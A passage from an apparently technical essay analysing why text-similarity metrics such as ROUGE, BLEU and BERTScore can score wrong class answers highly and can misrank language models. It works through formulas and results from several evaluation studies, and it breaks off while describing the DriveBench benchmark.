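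It is unclear how many of these extra matches are correct. Shahi and Hummel introduced the looser rules to accept near misses such as "Computer Science" for "Computer Science & Engineering". That match is correct if no other class on the list is called "Computer Science". But the edit rule rejects it because the similarity of the two strings is only 0.53, and it also rejects "Social" for "Social Science", at 0.43. This may be why the edit rule adds so few matches. The cosine rule could accept both.

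But the prompt asks for one name from a list. If a model answers with a name from the list and fails exact match, it has chosen the wrong class, however high the cosine between the two names. The cosine rule can correctly add a match only when the answer words a label differently from the list. Neighbouring topics within one subject are the labels most likely to have similar embeddings, so the rule is least reliable for the labels where it adds the most matches.

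A cosine of 0.7 may not be unusual between different labels. *What Remains OOD?*, a 2026 benchmark of visual concepts, compares 560 concept phrases with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The median cosine between a phrase and its nearest class name was 0.71. This figure comes from CLIP, so it may not hold for the network that Shahi and Hummel used.

Shahi and Hummel checked 100 of Llama's misclassified papers by hand, but not the answers that only the looser rules accepted, so we don't know how many of those answers were real matches. One case in the manual check was hard to judge. The reference was a single topic called "Hydrogeology, Hydrology, Limnology, Urban Water Management, Water Chemistry, Integrated Water Resources Management", and the model answered "Hydrology". Shahi and Hummel were reluctant to count this as correct. The answer names one of the six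 listed fields, but its ROUGE-1 F1 is only 0.15, compared with 0.67 for "spam" when the reference is "not spam".

Small differences between the rules may also be unreliable. An exact match has a similarity of 1 and must pass both cut-offs, so a looser rule can't give lower accuracy on the same outputs. Yet for Mistral Nemo's topics, with no examples in the prompt, the paper reports 21.3% for exact match, 21.2% for edit similarity and 21.1% for cosine. Either the figures contain an error or the three rules didn't score the same outputs. A gain of 0.2 points from the edit rule is no larger than the 0.2-point discrepancy here.

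## Why can a sentence with the wrong class score high?

A model that answers "right" when the reference is the bare label "left" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0. If the same wrong word ends a 20-word sentence that otherwise repeats the reference, the score is 0.95. The 19 shared words account for the difference, and they raise BLEU, BERTScore and GPTScore too. BERTScore is inflated further because words for opposite classes have similar embeddings and even unrelated texts get a high raw score.

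### One wrong word among many

Suppose an output differs from an n-word reference only in the last word, which names the class. If the wrong word doesn't occur elsewhere in the reference, n − 1 of the n words match, so ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all (n − 1)/n. The longest common subsequence also has n − 1 words, so ROUGE-L has the same value.

For BLEU, count the runs of k consecutive words. A text of n words has n − k + 1 of them, and only the last one contains the wrong word, so n − k match. The four precisions are

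(n − 1)/n, (n − 2)/(n − 1), (n − 3)/(n − 2) and (n − 4)/(n − 3)

When they are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves (n − 4)/n. There is no brevity penalty because the lengths are equal, so

BLEU-4 = ((n − 4)/n)^(1/4)

With n = 20 this is the fourth root of 0.8, or about 0.95.

A wrong word in the middle does more damage. If it has at least three words on each side, it belongs to k different runs of length k, so only n − 2k + 1 of the n − k + 1 runs match. For 20 words the precisions are 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17. Their product is 0.54 and its fourth root is 0.86. The general formula is

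BLEU-4 = ((n − 5)(n − 7) / (n(n − 2)))^(1/4)

| Words in the sentence | ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | BLEU-4, last word wrong | BLEU-4, middle word wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The answer is equally wrong in every row and column, so BLEU's extra penalty in the last column reflects only the class word's position in the sentence.

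A correct answer can score lower than a wrong one if its wording differs from the reference. Suppose a correct answer changes two of the 20 words, writing "car" for "vehicle" and "going" for "turning". Its ROUGE-1 is 0.90, below the 0.95 of the answer with the wrong class. Longer sentences leave more room for harmless changes like these, while the class still counts as one word. A cut-off between 0.95 and 1 would separate correct from wrong answers if every correct output copied the reference in full, and a model that has learned the reference template through fine-tuning may come close to this.

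BERTScore averages over tokens, so it dilutes the error in the same way. Suppose each shared token has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart, and the wrong class word has a cosine of c with its best match. Precision, recall and F1 are then all

(n − 1 + c)/n = 1 − (1 − c)/n

If two 20-token sentences differ only in the class word, and the vectors of the right and wrong class words have cosine similarity c, an embedding-based score is roughly (19 + c)/20. With c = 0.9 the score is 0.995. With c = 0 it would be 0.95, the same as ROUGE-1. The formula somewhat overstates the problem, because the vectors depend on context and a wrong word also shifts the vectors of its neighbours. If the 19 shared tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, the score with c = 0.9 would be 0.976.

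When GPTScore averages log-probabilities over an answer's n tokens, replacing a class word of probability p with one of probability q lowers the score by ln(p/q)/n if the other probabilities stay the same. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.2, the score falls by 1.25 for a one-token label, 0.21 for a six-token sentence and 0.06 for a 20-token sentence. Wording that makes every token of a correct answer 6% less probable also lowers the score by about 0.06. Summing the log-probabilities instead keeps the drop at 1.25 for any length, but penalizes long answers.

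The position of the class word also matters, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. If the class comes first, a reason that fits only the correct class becomes less probable after the wrong one, which widens the score gap between the correct and wrong sentences. But if the model gives a reason that supports its wrong class, the rest of the sentence may be as probable as in a correct answer.

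### Opposites have similar vectors

Rival class names have similar embeddings because they appear in mostly the same contexts. The same is true of sentences that affirm and deny a statement. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MPNet, a network that turns a sentence into one vector. "Global warming is real" has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

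In BERTScore, a high c makes the loss on the class word small, and dividing by n makes it even smaller. The optional idf weighting, which gives rare words more weight, can offset only the division. Even if the class word had all the weight, a wrong class with a cosine of 0.9 would still score 0.9.

The embeddings are only part of the cause, though. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated the effect of opposite meaning from the effect of shared wording. Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 statements: two that agreed with the original and two that contradicted it, with one of each in similar words and one in different words. Nine encoder set-ups then scored the 80 pairs on two tasks.

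People usually contradict a sentence by changing a word or two and agree with it by rephrasing it. Frias measured word overlap with the Jaccard index, the share of the distinct words in two texts that occur in both, and found about 0.72 for a natural reversal and 0.06 for a faithful rewrite. When Frias compared closely worded contradictions with freely worded agreements, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task. In those 13, every contradiction scored above every agreement. With wording held equal, the AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two best encoders separated complete reversals from equally close paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90.

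Much of the scores' apparent failure to separate opposites therefore comes from shared wording. The exact figures may not carry over, because the corpus has only ten pairs in each cell and the scores are cosines between whole-sentence vectors rather than BERTScores. But a tester who scores natural answers gets the unbalanced comparison. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on LLMs, includes a grader that accepts an answer if its cosine with the reference is at least 0.8. On Frias's pairs, this grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

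Training can also make a model score opposites as less similar. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned MPNet on 248,000 sets of three sentences: an original, a cautious version (with "probably", for instance) and a negated version. The training moved the cautious version closer to the original and the negated version further away. The cosine for the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the one for the agreeing sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. On a search benchmark built from contrasting queries, the model ranked 40.6% of query pairs correctly, up from 8.1%, where guessing gives 25%. But its average score over 56 general datasets fell from 58.8 to 57.1.

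### Tests that reverse one word

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tests the metrics on machine translations with deliberate errors. Each example has a human reference of 15 to 25 words, a sound machine translation, and a copy of that translation with exactly one error added. Most kinds of error have about 1,000 examples. In one example, the drug that should relieve "pain" relieves "pleasure".

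BERTScore scored the original translation above a copy with an antonym error in 98.3% of cases, and above a copy with a negation error in 99.6%. BLEU did so in only 65.4% of the antonym cases. Karpinska and colleagues count a tie as a failure, and BLEU ties whenever the original word didn't match the reference.

BERTScore nearly always falls when a sentence's meaning is reversed and nothing else changes, but the drop is small. Karpinska and colleagues express it as a fraction of the drop that an empty output would cause. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) lists BERTScore's drops on this scale as 0.15 for an antonym, 0.21 for a negation, 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case, and only 0.044 for a wrong number. A correct answer with different capitals could therefore lose more than an answer with the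 opposite meaning.

Anschütz and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can make a metric more sensitive to negation. They fine-tuned a small version of BLEURT, which uses a BERT network to predict a quality score, on negated and paraphrased sentences. The fine-tuned version had a value of 0.93 for negation, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20.

In most evaluations, correct and wrong answers also differ in wording. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (Hanna and Bojar, 2021) tested this case with German-to-English machine translations that had known errors. Each came with two correct versions: an editor's correction of that translation and an independent human translation. The test was whether BERTScore scored a correct version higher than the flawed one.

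With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore rated the editor's correction above the flawed original in at least 97% of cases for every kind of error. Hanna and Bojar then used the correction as the reference and compared the flawed translation, which shared most of its wording, with the independent translation, which was correct but phrased differently. BERTScore rated the correct translation higher in only 46.2% of the sentences with a wrong word choice. The rate was at or below 50% for every kind of error except untranslated words, where it reached 72.7%. BLEU rated the correct translation higher in less than 13% of cases for every kind of error.

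Most of those errors didn't reverse the meaning, so the percentages can't be read as error rates for classes. But Hanna and Bojar's second test is close to what happens when a wrong answer follows the reference's template and a correct answer doesn't. The 98% in *DEMETR* and the 46% here are compatible, because only that test compares a sentence with the right meaning to one with wording closer to the reference's.

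Sentence embeddings can also score a negation as more similar than a harmless rewording, even when the rewording is tiny. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence from a grant notice, which states that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the sentences gives 0.98. This is a single pair, chosen to illustrate the problem.

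### Why unrelated texts already score high

Even the lowest raw BERTScores are high, partly because a network's vectors don't spread evenly in all directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measures this unevenness, called anisotropy, as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different contexts. The average is near 0 if the vectors point equally in all directions, and gets closer to 1 as they cluster in one region.

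BERTScore raises the scores of unrelated sentences further by pairing each token with its best match in the other sentence, because the best of 20 cosines is at least as high as their average. Unrelated English sentences also usually share a few words such as "the" and "is", which match well whatever the sentences are about.

*REBEAL* (2026), a study of translation metrics, corrupts reference translations in several ways and records the change in score. Even a sentence that doesn't correspond to the source text lowers BERTScore by only 0.066 on average. Flipping the polarity of a statement lowers it by 0.011, a sixth as much.

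Rescaling with the baseline b, the average score of random sentence pairs, multiplies every difference between scores by 1/(1 − b). If b were 0.85, the two drops would grow to 0.44 and 0.07. They would be easier to see, but one would still be about a sixth of the other, and the spread among correct answers would grow by the same factor. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers. Hanna and Bojar's near-chance results came from scores that were already rescaled.

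A narrow range makes raw scores and their averages look better than they are, but it can't by itself put a wrong answer above a correct one, as dilution and similar vectors can.

*LexFlip* (2026), by contrast, has a wide range of scores. It makes small edits that reverse the meaning of French legal sentences, such as deleting "ne pas" ("not") or swapping "before" and "after". With CamemBERTv2, a French BERT-type model, the BERTScore is 1.000 for an identical sentence, 0.193 for an unrelated statute, and 0.982 for one with its meaning reversed. The reversal therefore lowers the score by only about 2% of the distance between identical and unrelated.

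The other embedding metrics in *LexFlip* did little better, using at most 3.9% of their range on these edits. A model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, applied in both directions, used 67% of its range on the same edits.

### Medical conclusions from reversed evidence

All these tests used sentences that someone had edited, whereas in *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had language models write the wrong texts. Their benchmark contains 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. A model receives the abstracts of those studies and writes a conclusion, which Ha and colleagues compare with the published one.

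In one version of the test, Ha and colleagues gave the models abstracts with reversed findings. An LLM had rewritten the abstracts, with instructions to change only the results and not the study design or methods. The models mostly followed the false evidence and wrote false conclusions in fluent medical prose. Three LLM judges rated every conclusion from 0 to 5 for agreement with the published one, and Ha and colleagues also calculated BERTScore F1.

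| Model | BERTScore, true evidence | BERTScore, reversed evidence | Judges, true evidence | Judges, reversed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| O4 Mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.840 | 2.58 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
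| Qwen3 8B DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.842 | 2.55 | 1.17 |

The judges' ratings fell by more than half for every model. BERTScore fell only for Gemini, by 0.010, and rose slightly for five of the other six. The standard errors are between 0.010 and 0.013, so none of these BERTScore changes means much. Rescaling wouldn't help, because with an assumed b of 0.80, Gemini's scores would become 0.275 and 0.225, but their standard errors would grow to 0.055 and 0.060.

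All three causes may contribute here. A conclusion that a drug works and one that it doesn't will name the same drug, patients and outcomes, and the words that differ, such as "increased" and "reduced", are likely to have similar vectors. But the test can't separate the causes, and BERTScore was also insensitive to differences other than reversal. Gemini's conclusions scored 0.850 when it received no abstracts and had to rely on its training.

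The paper reports only averages, so it doesn't show how often a false conclusion scored above a true one on the same question. It also doesn't name the network used to compute BERTScore. The judges' ratings are less certain for conclusions from reversed abstracts, because the check against human ratings didn't include them. In that check, which covered 20 meta-analyses, the judges' ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with those of people with medical or biological training. A rating of 0 means that a conclusion contradicts the published one, and 1 means that it is substantially different, so averages near 1 suggest that many of the false conclusions weren't exact opposites.

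### Sixty pairs of user stories

In *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025) put together 60 pairs of user stories to choose a metric for them. User stories are short statements of what software should do for someone, and they follow the template "As a [user role], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". The pairs were in three groups of 20. The first group had minor changes of wording, and the second had the same meaning with about half the words changed. The third had different meanings, such as encrypting stored documents for security versus compressing them to save space.

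| Metric | Minor changes | Half the words changed | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, bert-base-uncased | 97 | 85 | 60 |
| BERTScore, roberta-large | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| BERTScore, deberta-large | 97 | 90 | 84 |
| BLEU | 90 | 65 | 56 |
| ROUGE-L | 89 | 55 | 50 |

Pairs with different meanings still averaged 81 and 84 out of 100 under two of the three networks. Ouf and colleagues concluded that these two were poor at telling different meanings apart and chose bert-base-uncased, which gave such pairs an average of 60.

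For roberta-large, this conclusion may reflect the narrow range of scores more than a real failure. Its average for paraphrases is 15 points higher than its average for different meanings. If its b were 0.80, rescaling would turn 96 and 81 into 80 and 5, which looks like an excellent separation. But the paper reports only averages, and how well the scores separate the two groups also depends on how much they vary within each group. The gaps for deberta-large (6 points) and ROUGE-L (5 points) look weaker, but the same uncertainty applies to them.

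Ouf and colleagues selected the pairs by hand, and twenty per group is very few. The different-meaning pairs are also easier to detect than a copied sentence with the wrong class, because both the goal and the benefit change. Ouf and colleagues still used these averages to set their cut-offs, treating a BERTScore of 0.65 or less as a sign that the meaning had changed. No model's average later fell below 0.74 for any length of code, which they took to mean that the generated stories had kept their meaning. But a story that copies the reference and gets one decisive word wrong would probably also score far above 0.65.

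## Can average similarity stand in for accuracy?

Papers usually report similarity as one average per model, and readers compare the averages to decide which model is better. This comparison can identify the better model even if the scores are wrong for many individual answers. But a model's average depends on the wording of its answers as well as on how many are correct.

### What the average consists of

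Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right. Let m₁ be the mean similarity of its right answers to their references, and m₀ the mean similarity of its wrong answers. Then

average similarity = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀ = m₀ + a × (m₁ − m₀)

Average similarity therefore changes by only m₁ − m₀ times the change in accuracy. If right answers average 0.95 and wrong ones 0.88, that factor is 0.07. A model with 90% accuracy would then have an average similarity of 0.943, and a model with 60% accuracy would have 0.922. A reader who sees only those two averages could easily think the models are about equally good.

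A small factor doesn't by itself spoil the ranking. If all models share the same m₁ and m₀, and m₁ is higher, the average rises in a straight line with accuracy and both measures rank the models in the same order. A tester who knows m₁ and m₀ can even recover the accuracy:

a = (average − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

On one-word labels, where average ROUGE-1 equals accuracy, m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0.

The ranking can be wrong when m₁ or m₀ differs between models. Models A and B below have the values just used. Model C gets only half its answers right but has learned to copy the style of the references, so both its right and its wrong answers get higher similarity scores.

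| Model | Accuracy | m₁ | m₀ | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.943 |
| B | 60% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.922 |
| C | 50% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.950 |

C is the least accurate model but ranks first by average similarity. A tester who assumed that C had the same m₁ and m₀ as the others would calculate its accuracy as (0.950 − 0.88)/0.07, or 100%.

The difference between two averages splits into a part due to accuracy and a part due to style. For A and C,

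average(A) − average(C) = (a(A) − a(C)) × (m₁(A) − m₀(A)) + a(C) × (m₁(A) − m₁(C)) + (1 − a(C)) × (m₀(A) − m₀(C))

The accuracy part is 0.40 × 0.07 = 0.028 in favour of A. The style part is 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.5 × (−0.05) = −0.035, which outweighs it.

The rankings can agree even when m₁ and m₀ vary, if the accuracy gaps are large enough. If one model's style raises both values by 0.01 and the factor is 0.07, the other model must lead by more than 14 accuracy points to rank first. With a factor of 0.5, a lead of just over 2 points is enough. A larger test set reduces random error but not the effect of style, and rescaling BERTScore doesn't change the ranking.

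### The same score can mean different quality

Real machine translation systems differ in this way. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, studied 15 systems that translated Chinese into English for a 2023 competition. Experts had marked the errors in 1,177 translated segments per system and weighted them by severity, producing grades that fall further below zero as the errors get worse. The automatic metric was XCOMET, which correlated best with human judgments in that competition.

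For each system, von Däniken and colleagues estimated the average human grade for each XCOMET score. A score of 0.7 corresponded to a grade of −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, which experts ranked best, and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, which they ranked worst. XCOMET ranked NLLB-Greedy 12th instead of 15th and swapped the top two systems.

They also converted XCOMET's scores to human grades, using one curve fitted to all the systems together, and calculated the overall error for each system. The errors ranged from 0.82 points too low to 2.00 points too high. That 2.82-point spread is more than half the 4.47-point gap between the best and worst systems in the experts' grades.

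XCOMET's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the grades of individual segments, which is high for this task. But a correlation pooled over all systems doesn't test whether a given score reflects the same quality in each system. A metric can therefore correlate well with segment grades and still rank systems incorrectly.

### Correcting for a metric's errors

If a tester uses a cut-off to turn a similarity score into a verdict, m₁ is the share of right answers the metric accepts, and m₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) derive the same two equations for this case and use the second to estimate accuracy. Suppose a metric accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 55% of a model's answers, the estimated accuracy is (0.55 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30),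 or 50%.

The tester needs a sample of human verdicts to estimate the two rates, and rates from one model may not apply to another. If a second model copies the reference style so well that the metric accepts 50% of its wrong answers, the acceptance rate will be 65% when its true accuracy is 50%. Using the first model's rates, the tester would estimate an accuracy of 70%.

Errors also make the metric less able to detect differences. By the 2022 paper's calculations, 1,000 ratings from a metric that is right 70% of the time can detect a difference in accuracy between two systems of about 11 points, while 1,000 ratings from a perfect metric can detect a difference of about 4 points. A hundred human ratings alone can detect a difference of about 13 points, and adding 1,000 ratings from the 70% metric lowers this to 8.5. The metric's ratings can therefore supplement a small human sample, but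 only if the tester knows how often the metric is wrong.

### Near-identical averages on Reddit questions

Many papers report average similarity without measuring correctness. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 11,515 questions posted to Reddit's r/AskReddit in September 2025. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, wrote the reference answers by summarizing users' replies. All figures in the table are percentages.

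| Model | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.97 | 84.83 | 99.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.81 | 84.03 | 99.47 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.28 | 83.33 | 99.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.13 | 83.29 | 99.20 |

The cosine scores, which compare one averaged RoBERTa vector per text, span only 0.41 points. The ROUGE-1 scores span 10.8 points in the table, although the paper's text gives the range as 13. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserve the meaning of the references while using different words.

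The paper's examples make it doubtful that average similarity can stand in for accuracy. One question asks for the strangest unsolved mystery, and the reference mentions the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, among others. Gemma answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, which isn't in the reference, and got a cosine similarity of 99.52%. The answer is sensible but doesn't preserve the meaning of the reference. GPT-OSS answered a question about common words at work with a bare list ("Hello, thanks, please" and so on) and still got 97.95%. The lowest score for any of Gemma's answers was 97.9%. The paper gives no scores for answers paired with references for other questions, so readers can't tell whether 99.5% is high.

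The 0.41-point difference also cannot be converted into a difference in accuracy. If right answers averaged 99.6% similarity and wrong ones 99.0% for every model, it would correspond to a 68-point difference in accuracy. If right and wrong answers had the same average, it would reflect only style. For each model, the formula has three unknowns (accuracy, the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones), but the table gives only the overall average. Many of the questions also ask about opinions or personal habits, so they have no right answer. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge that they measured alignment with the community's views, not factual correctness.

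The table can show which model's answers are most similar to the summaries under a given metric, but a few odd outputs can change that ranking. GPT-OSS has a lower mean cosine than Gemma but a higher median, 99.40% against 99.25%. Its lowest score is 0, and its standard deviation is 4.9 points, compared with 0.27 for Gemma. Those figures are consistent with about 28 of its 11,515 answers scoring 0, possibly because the outputs were empty. Without those answers, its mean would be about 99.34%, above Gemma's.

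The paper also used a model that tests whether one text follows from another. The model classed only 3% to 9% of the answers as following from the summary and 4% to 7% as contradicting it. The low share that followed from the summary is further evidence against the claim that meaning was preserved. It doesn't show that the answers were bad, because one person's favourite mystery needn't follow from a summary of many people's favourites.

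### Questions whose answers are names

Average overlap scores can track accuracy well when the answers are short and distinctive. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) collected questions about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but not abroad, such as which city is home to the Tatra factory. Some questions are about a photograph. Five models answered the text questions and five answered the visual ones, in the local language and in English. Two native speakers judged each answer, and it counted as correct if both accepted it.

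The table shows how strongly each metric's scores correlate with these judgments. Pearson correlation uses the values, and Spearman correlation uses only their ranks. The metric chrF resembles ROUGE but compares runs of characters instead of words. The LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, answered yes or no.

| Metric | Text, across models (Pearson) | Text, across models (Spearman) | Text, answer by answer | Visual, across models (Spearman) |
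|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.88 | 0.73 | not reported | 0.67 |
| chrF | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.82 | not reported | −0.27 |
| LLM judge | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

BLEU, chrF and ROUGE-L all have Pearson correlations above 0.85 with accuracy on the text questions. But these are averages over six country-language combinations, each with only five models. With five models, swapping two adjacent models in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.9.

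Two of the six combinations also appear to contain an error. The paper gives the same automatic scores for the Ukrainian and Czech text questions, and its rank correlations for Ukraine match those duplicated scores. Leaving Ukraine out barely changes the Spearman averages, which become 0.75 for BLEU, 0.88 for chrF and 0.83 for ROUGE-L.

Libovický and colleagues attribute the good results of the overlap metrics to the many names of people, places and organizations in the answers. A name has few paraphrases, so a right answer usually repeats the reference and m₁ is high. A wrong name usually shares few words with the right one, so m₀ is low. The answers are also short, about 20 characters on average in Czech and Slovak, and few are full sentences, so there is little shared wording to raise the score of a wrong answer. In this way they are closer to one-word labels than to sentences that contain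 a class.

Names still cause some errors. "Karel Gott" and "Karel Kryl" are different Czech singers, but their shared first name gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.50. A correct answer can also score too low. The Czech reference for the Tatra question is "V Kopřivnici" ("in Kopřivnice"), where the town's name has a case ending. The correct answer "Kopřivnice" matches neither word, so its ROUGE-L is 0. It shares most of its characters with the reference, which may be why chrF does better than ROUGE-L on these languages.

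### Why single answers are harder

The answer-by-answer correlations are lower because single scores vary a great deal among right answers and among wrong ones. When one of two variables is simply right or wrong, the correlation is

r = (m₁ − m₀) × √(a(1 − a)) / s

where s is the standard deviation of all the scores. If half the answers are right, chrF's correlation of 0.59 means that right answers score about 1.2 standard deviations higher than wrong ones on average. That leaves considerable overlap between the two groups. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of this scatter, so the model averages can follow accuracy closely even though many single scores are misleading.

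The models in *CUS-QA* also differed widely in accuracy, from 23.0% to 58.7% on Czech questions in Czech. Differences between competing models are often much smaller, and correlations over such a wide range provide little evidence about these smaller differences. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that commonly reported improvements in metric scores may not reliably predict human judgments, and called for better metrics for systems that differ only slightly.

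The Czech questions asked in English include a real reversal:

| Model | Correct, human verdict | chrF | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Correct, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5% | 37.8 | 0.350 | 0.340 | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.0% | 23.2 | 0.175 | 0.093 | 38.3% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 31.5% | 20.4 | 0.142 | 0.075 | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.4% | 24.1 | 0.191 | 0.162 | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 14.5 | 0.087 | −0.003 | 26.8% |

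Llama 4 Scout answered 7.6 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on chrF, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, BLEU and BLEURT. The likely reason is that Scout's correct answers more often contained something superfluous, which lowers their similarity to a short reference. When Libovický and colleagues also required correct answers to be entirely true, free of extra information and coherent, the share of Scout's answers that qualified fell by 8.3 points, compared with 3.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The LLM judge ranked all five models in the same order as the human judges.

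### When most answers are wrong

BERTScore's negative correlation on the visual questions also fits the formula. When accuracy is low, 1 − a is close to 1, so the average is mostly m₀, which measures how closely a model's wrong answers resemble the references.

On the Czech visual questions in English, Llama 4 Scout was the most accurate model, with 13.3% correct, but had the lowest BERTScore, −0.077 (rescaled BERTScores can be negative). Idefics had the highest BERTScore, 0.137, with 3.1% correct. Both averages mostly reflect wrong answers, which were 87% of Scout's answers and 97% of idefics's. A short wrong name is closer in form to the correct name than a sentence declining to identify someone is. Libovický and colleagues report that models often refused to answer questions about faces in the Czech and Slovak photographs, but they don't report how much this affected BERTScore.

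The ranking of weak models is thus especially sensitive to style. When the questions were in English, the correlation was negative for all three countries, at −0.7 for Czechia and −0.5 for the other two. Five models per country are too few for the exact values to mean much, but the results don't support using BERTScore to rank models on this task.

### Exact match and the length of the answer

Similarity and accuracy can also diverge because string exact match becomes stricter as answers get longer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, analysed this effect in older models. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

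exact match ≈ p^L

An output of L tokens, each right with probability p, has about L × (1 − p) wrong tokens on average, so the share of right tokens is about p at any length.

| p, which is also the share of right tokens | Exact match, L = 1 | Exact match, L = 5 | Exact match, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

For a ten-token answer, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 0.80 to 0.99 lifts exact match from 11% to 90%, while token overlap rises only from 80% to 99%. Steady improvement on individual tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump in exact-match accuracy.

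Researchers were then debating "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts edits in tokens instead of characters, performance improved smoothly. Testing on more questions also showed that the smaller models' accuracy was very low but not zero.

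The choice of metric may not explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) found jumps on three text-generation tasks under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT as well as exact match. Edit distance also may not measure the relevant skill. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlated poorly with exact match and barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), questions whether it suits arithmetic. If the right sum is 4,321, edit distance scores the answers 4,322 and 9,321 equally because each has one wrong digit, but the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000.

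Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't really independent. If a single per-token accuracy p described each model, exact match and overlap would always rank the models in the same order, because both rise with p. But real errors can cluster, and then the two rankings can differ. Suppose model X gets nine of ten tokens right in every answer, while model Y gets half its answers completely right and only six of ten tokens right in the rest. X has the higher overlap, 0.90 against 0.80, but its exact match is 0% and Y's is 50%.

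When a model gives a class label within a fixed sentence, all the errors fall on one token, which is an extreme case of clustering. If the sentence has L tokens and the model always copies the other L − 1 correctly, exact match equals the class accuracy a, whatever the sentence length. The average overlap is 1 − (1 − a)/L. For ten tokens, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% lowers the overlap only from 0.99 to 0.96. Average overlap therefore obscures most of the errors here, whereas in arithmetic exact match may obscure partial progress.

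## What do tests that score the same answers both ways show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from edited sentences, pairs of labels, or averages. A more direct test would compute class accuracy and BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore on the same free-text answers. The driving benchmarks come close to this, and the most detailed results come from DriveBench, which Shaoyuan Xie, Lingdong Kong and colleagues built for *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*

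### The questions in DriveBench

DriveBench has 1,261 questions about 200 street scenes from the DriveLM dataset, and twelve vision-language models answer all of them. Which scores an answer gets depends on the type of question:

| Task | What the question asks | Questions | Accuracy | BLEU, ROUGE-L | GPT rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, multiple choice | Which way is this object moving? | 200 | yes | no | yes |
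| Perception, open | Which objects matter here? | 200 | no | yes | yes |
| Prediction, open | What should the car notice first? | 61 | no | yes | yes |
| Planning, open | What could the car safely do? | 600 | no | yes | yes |
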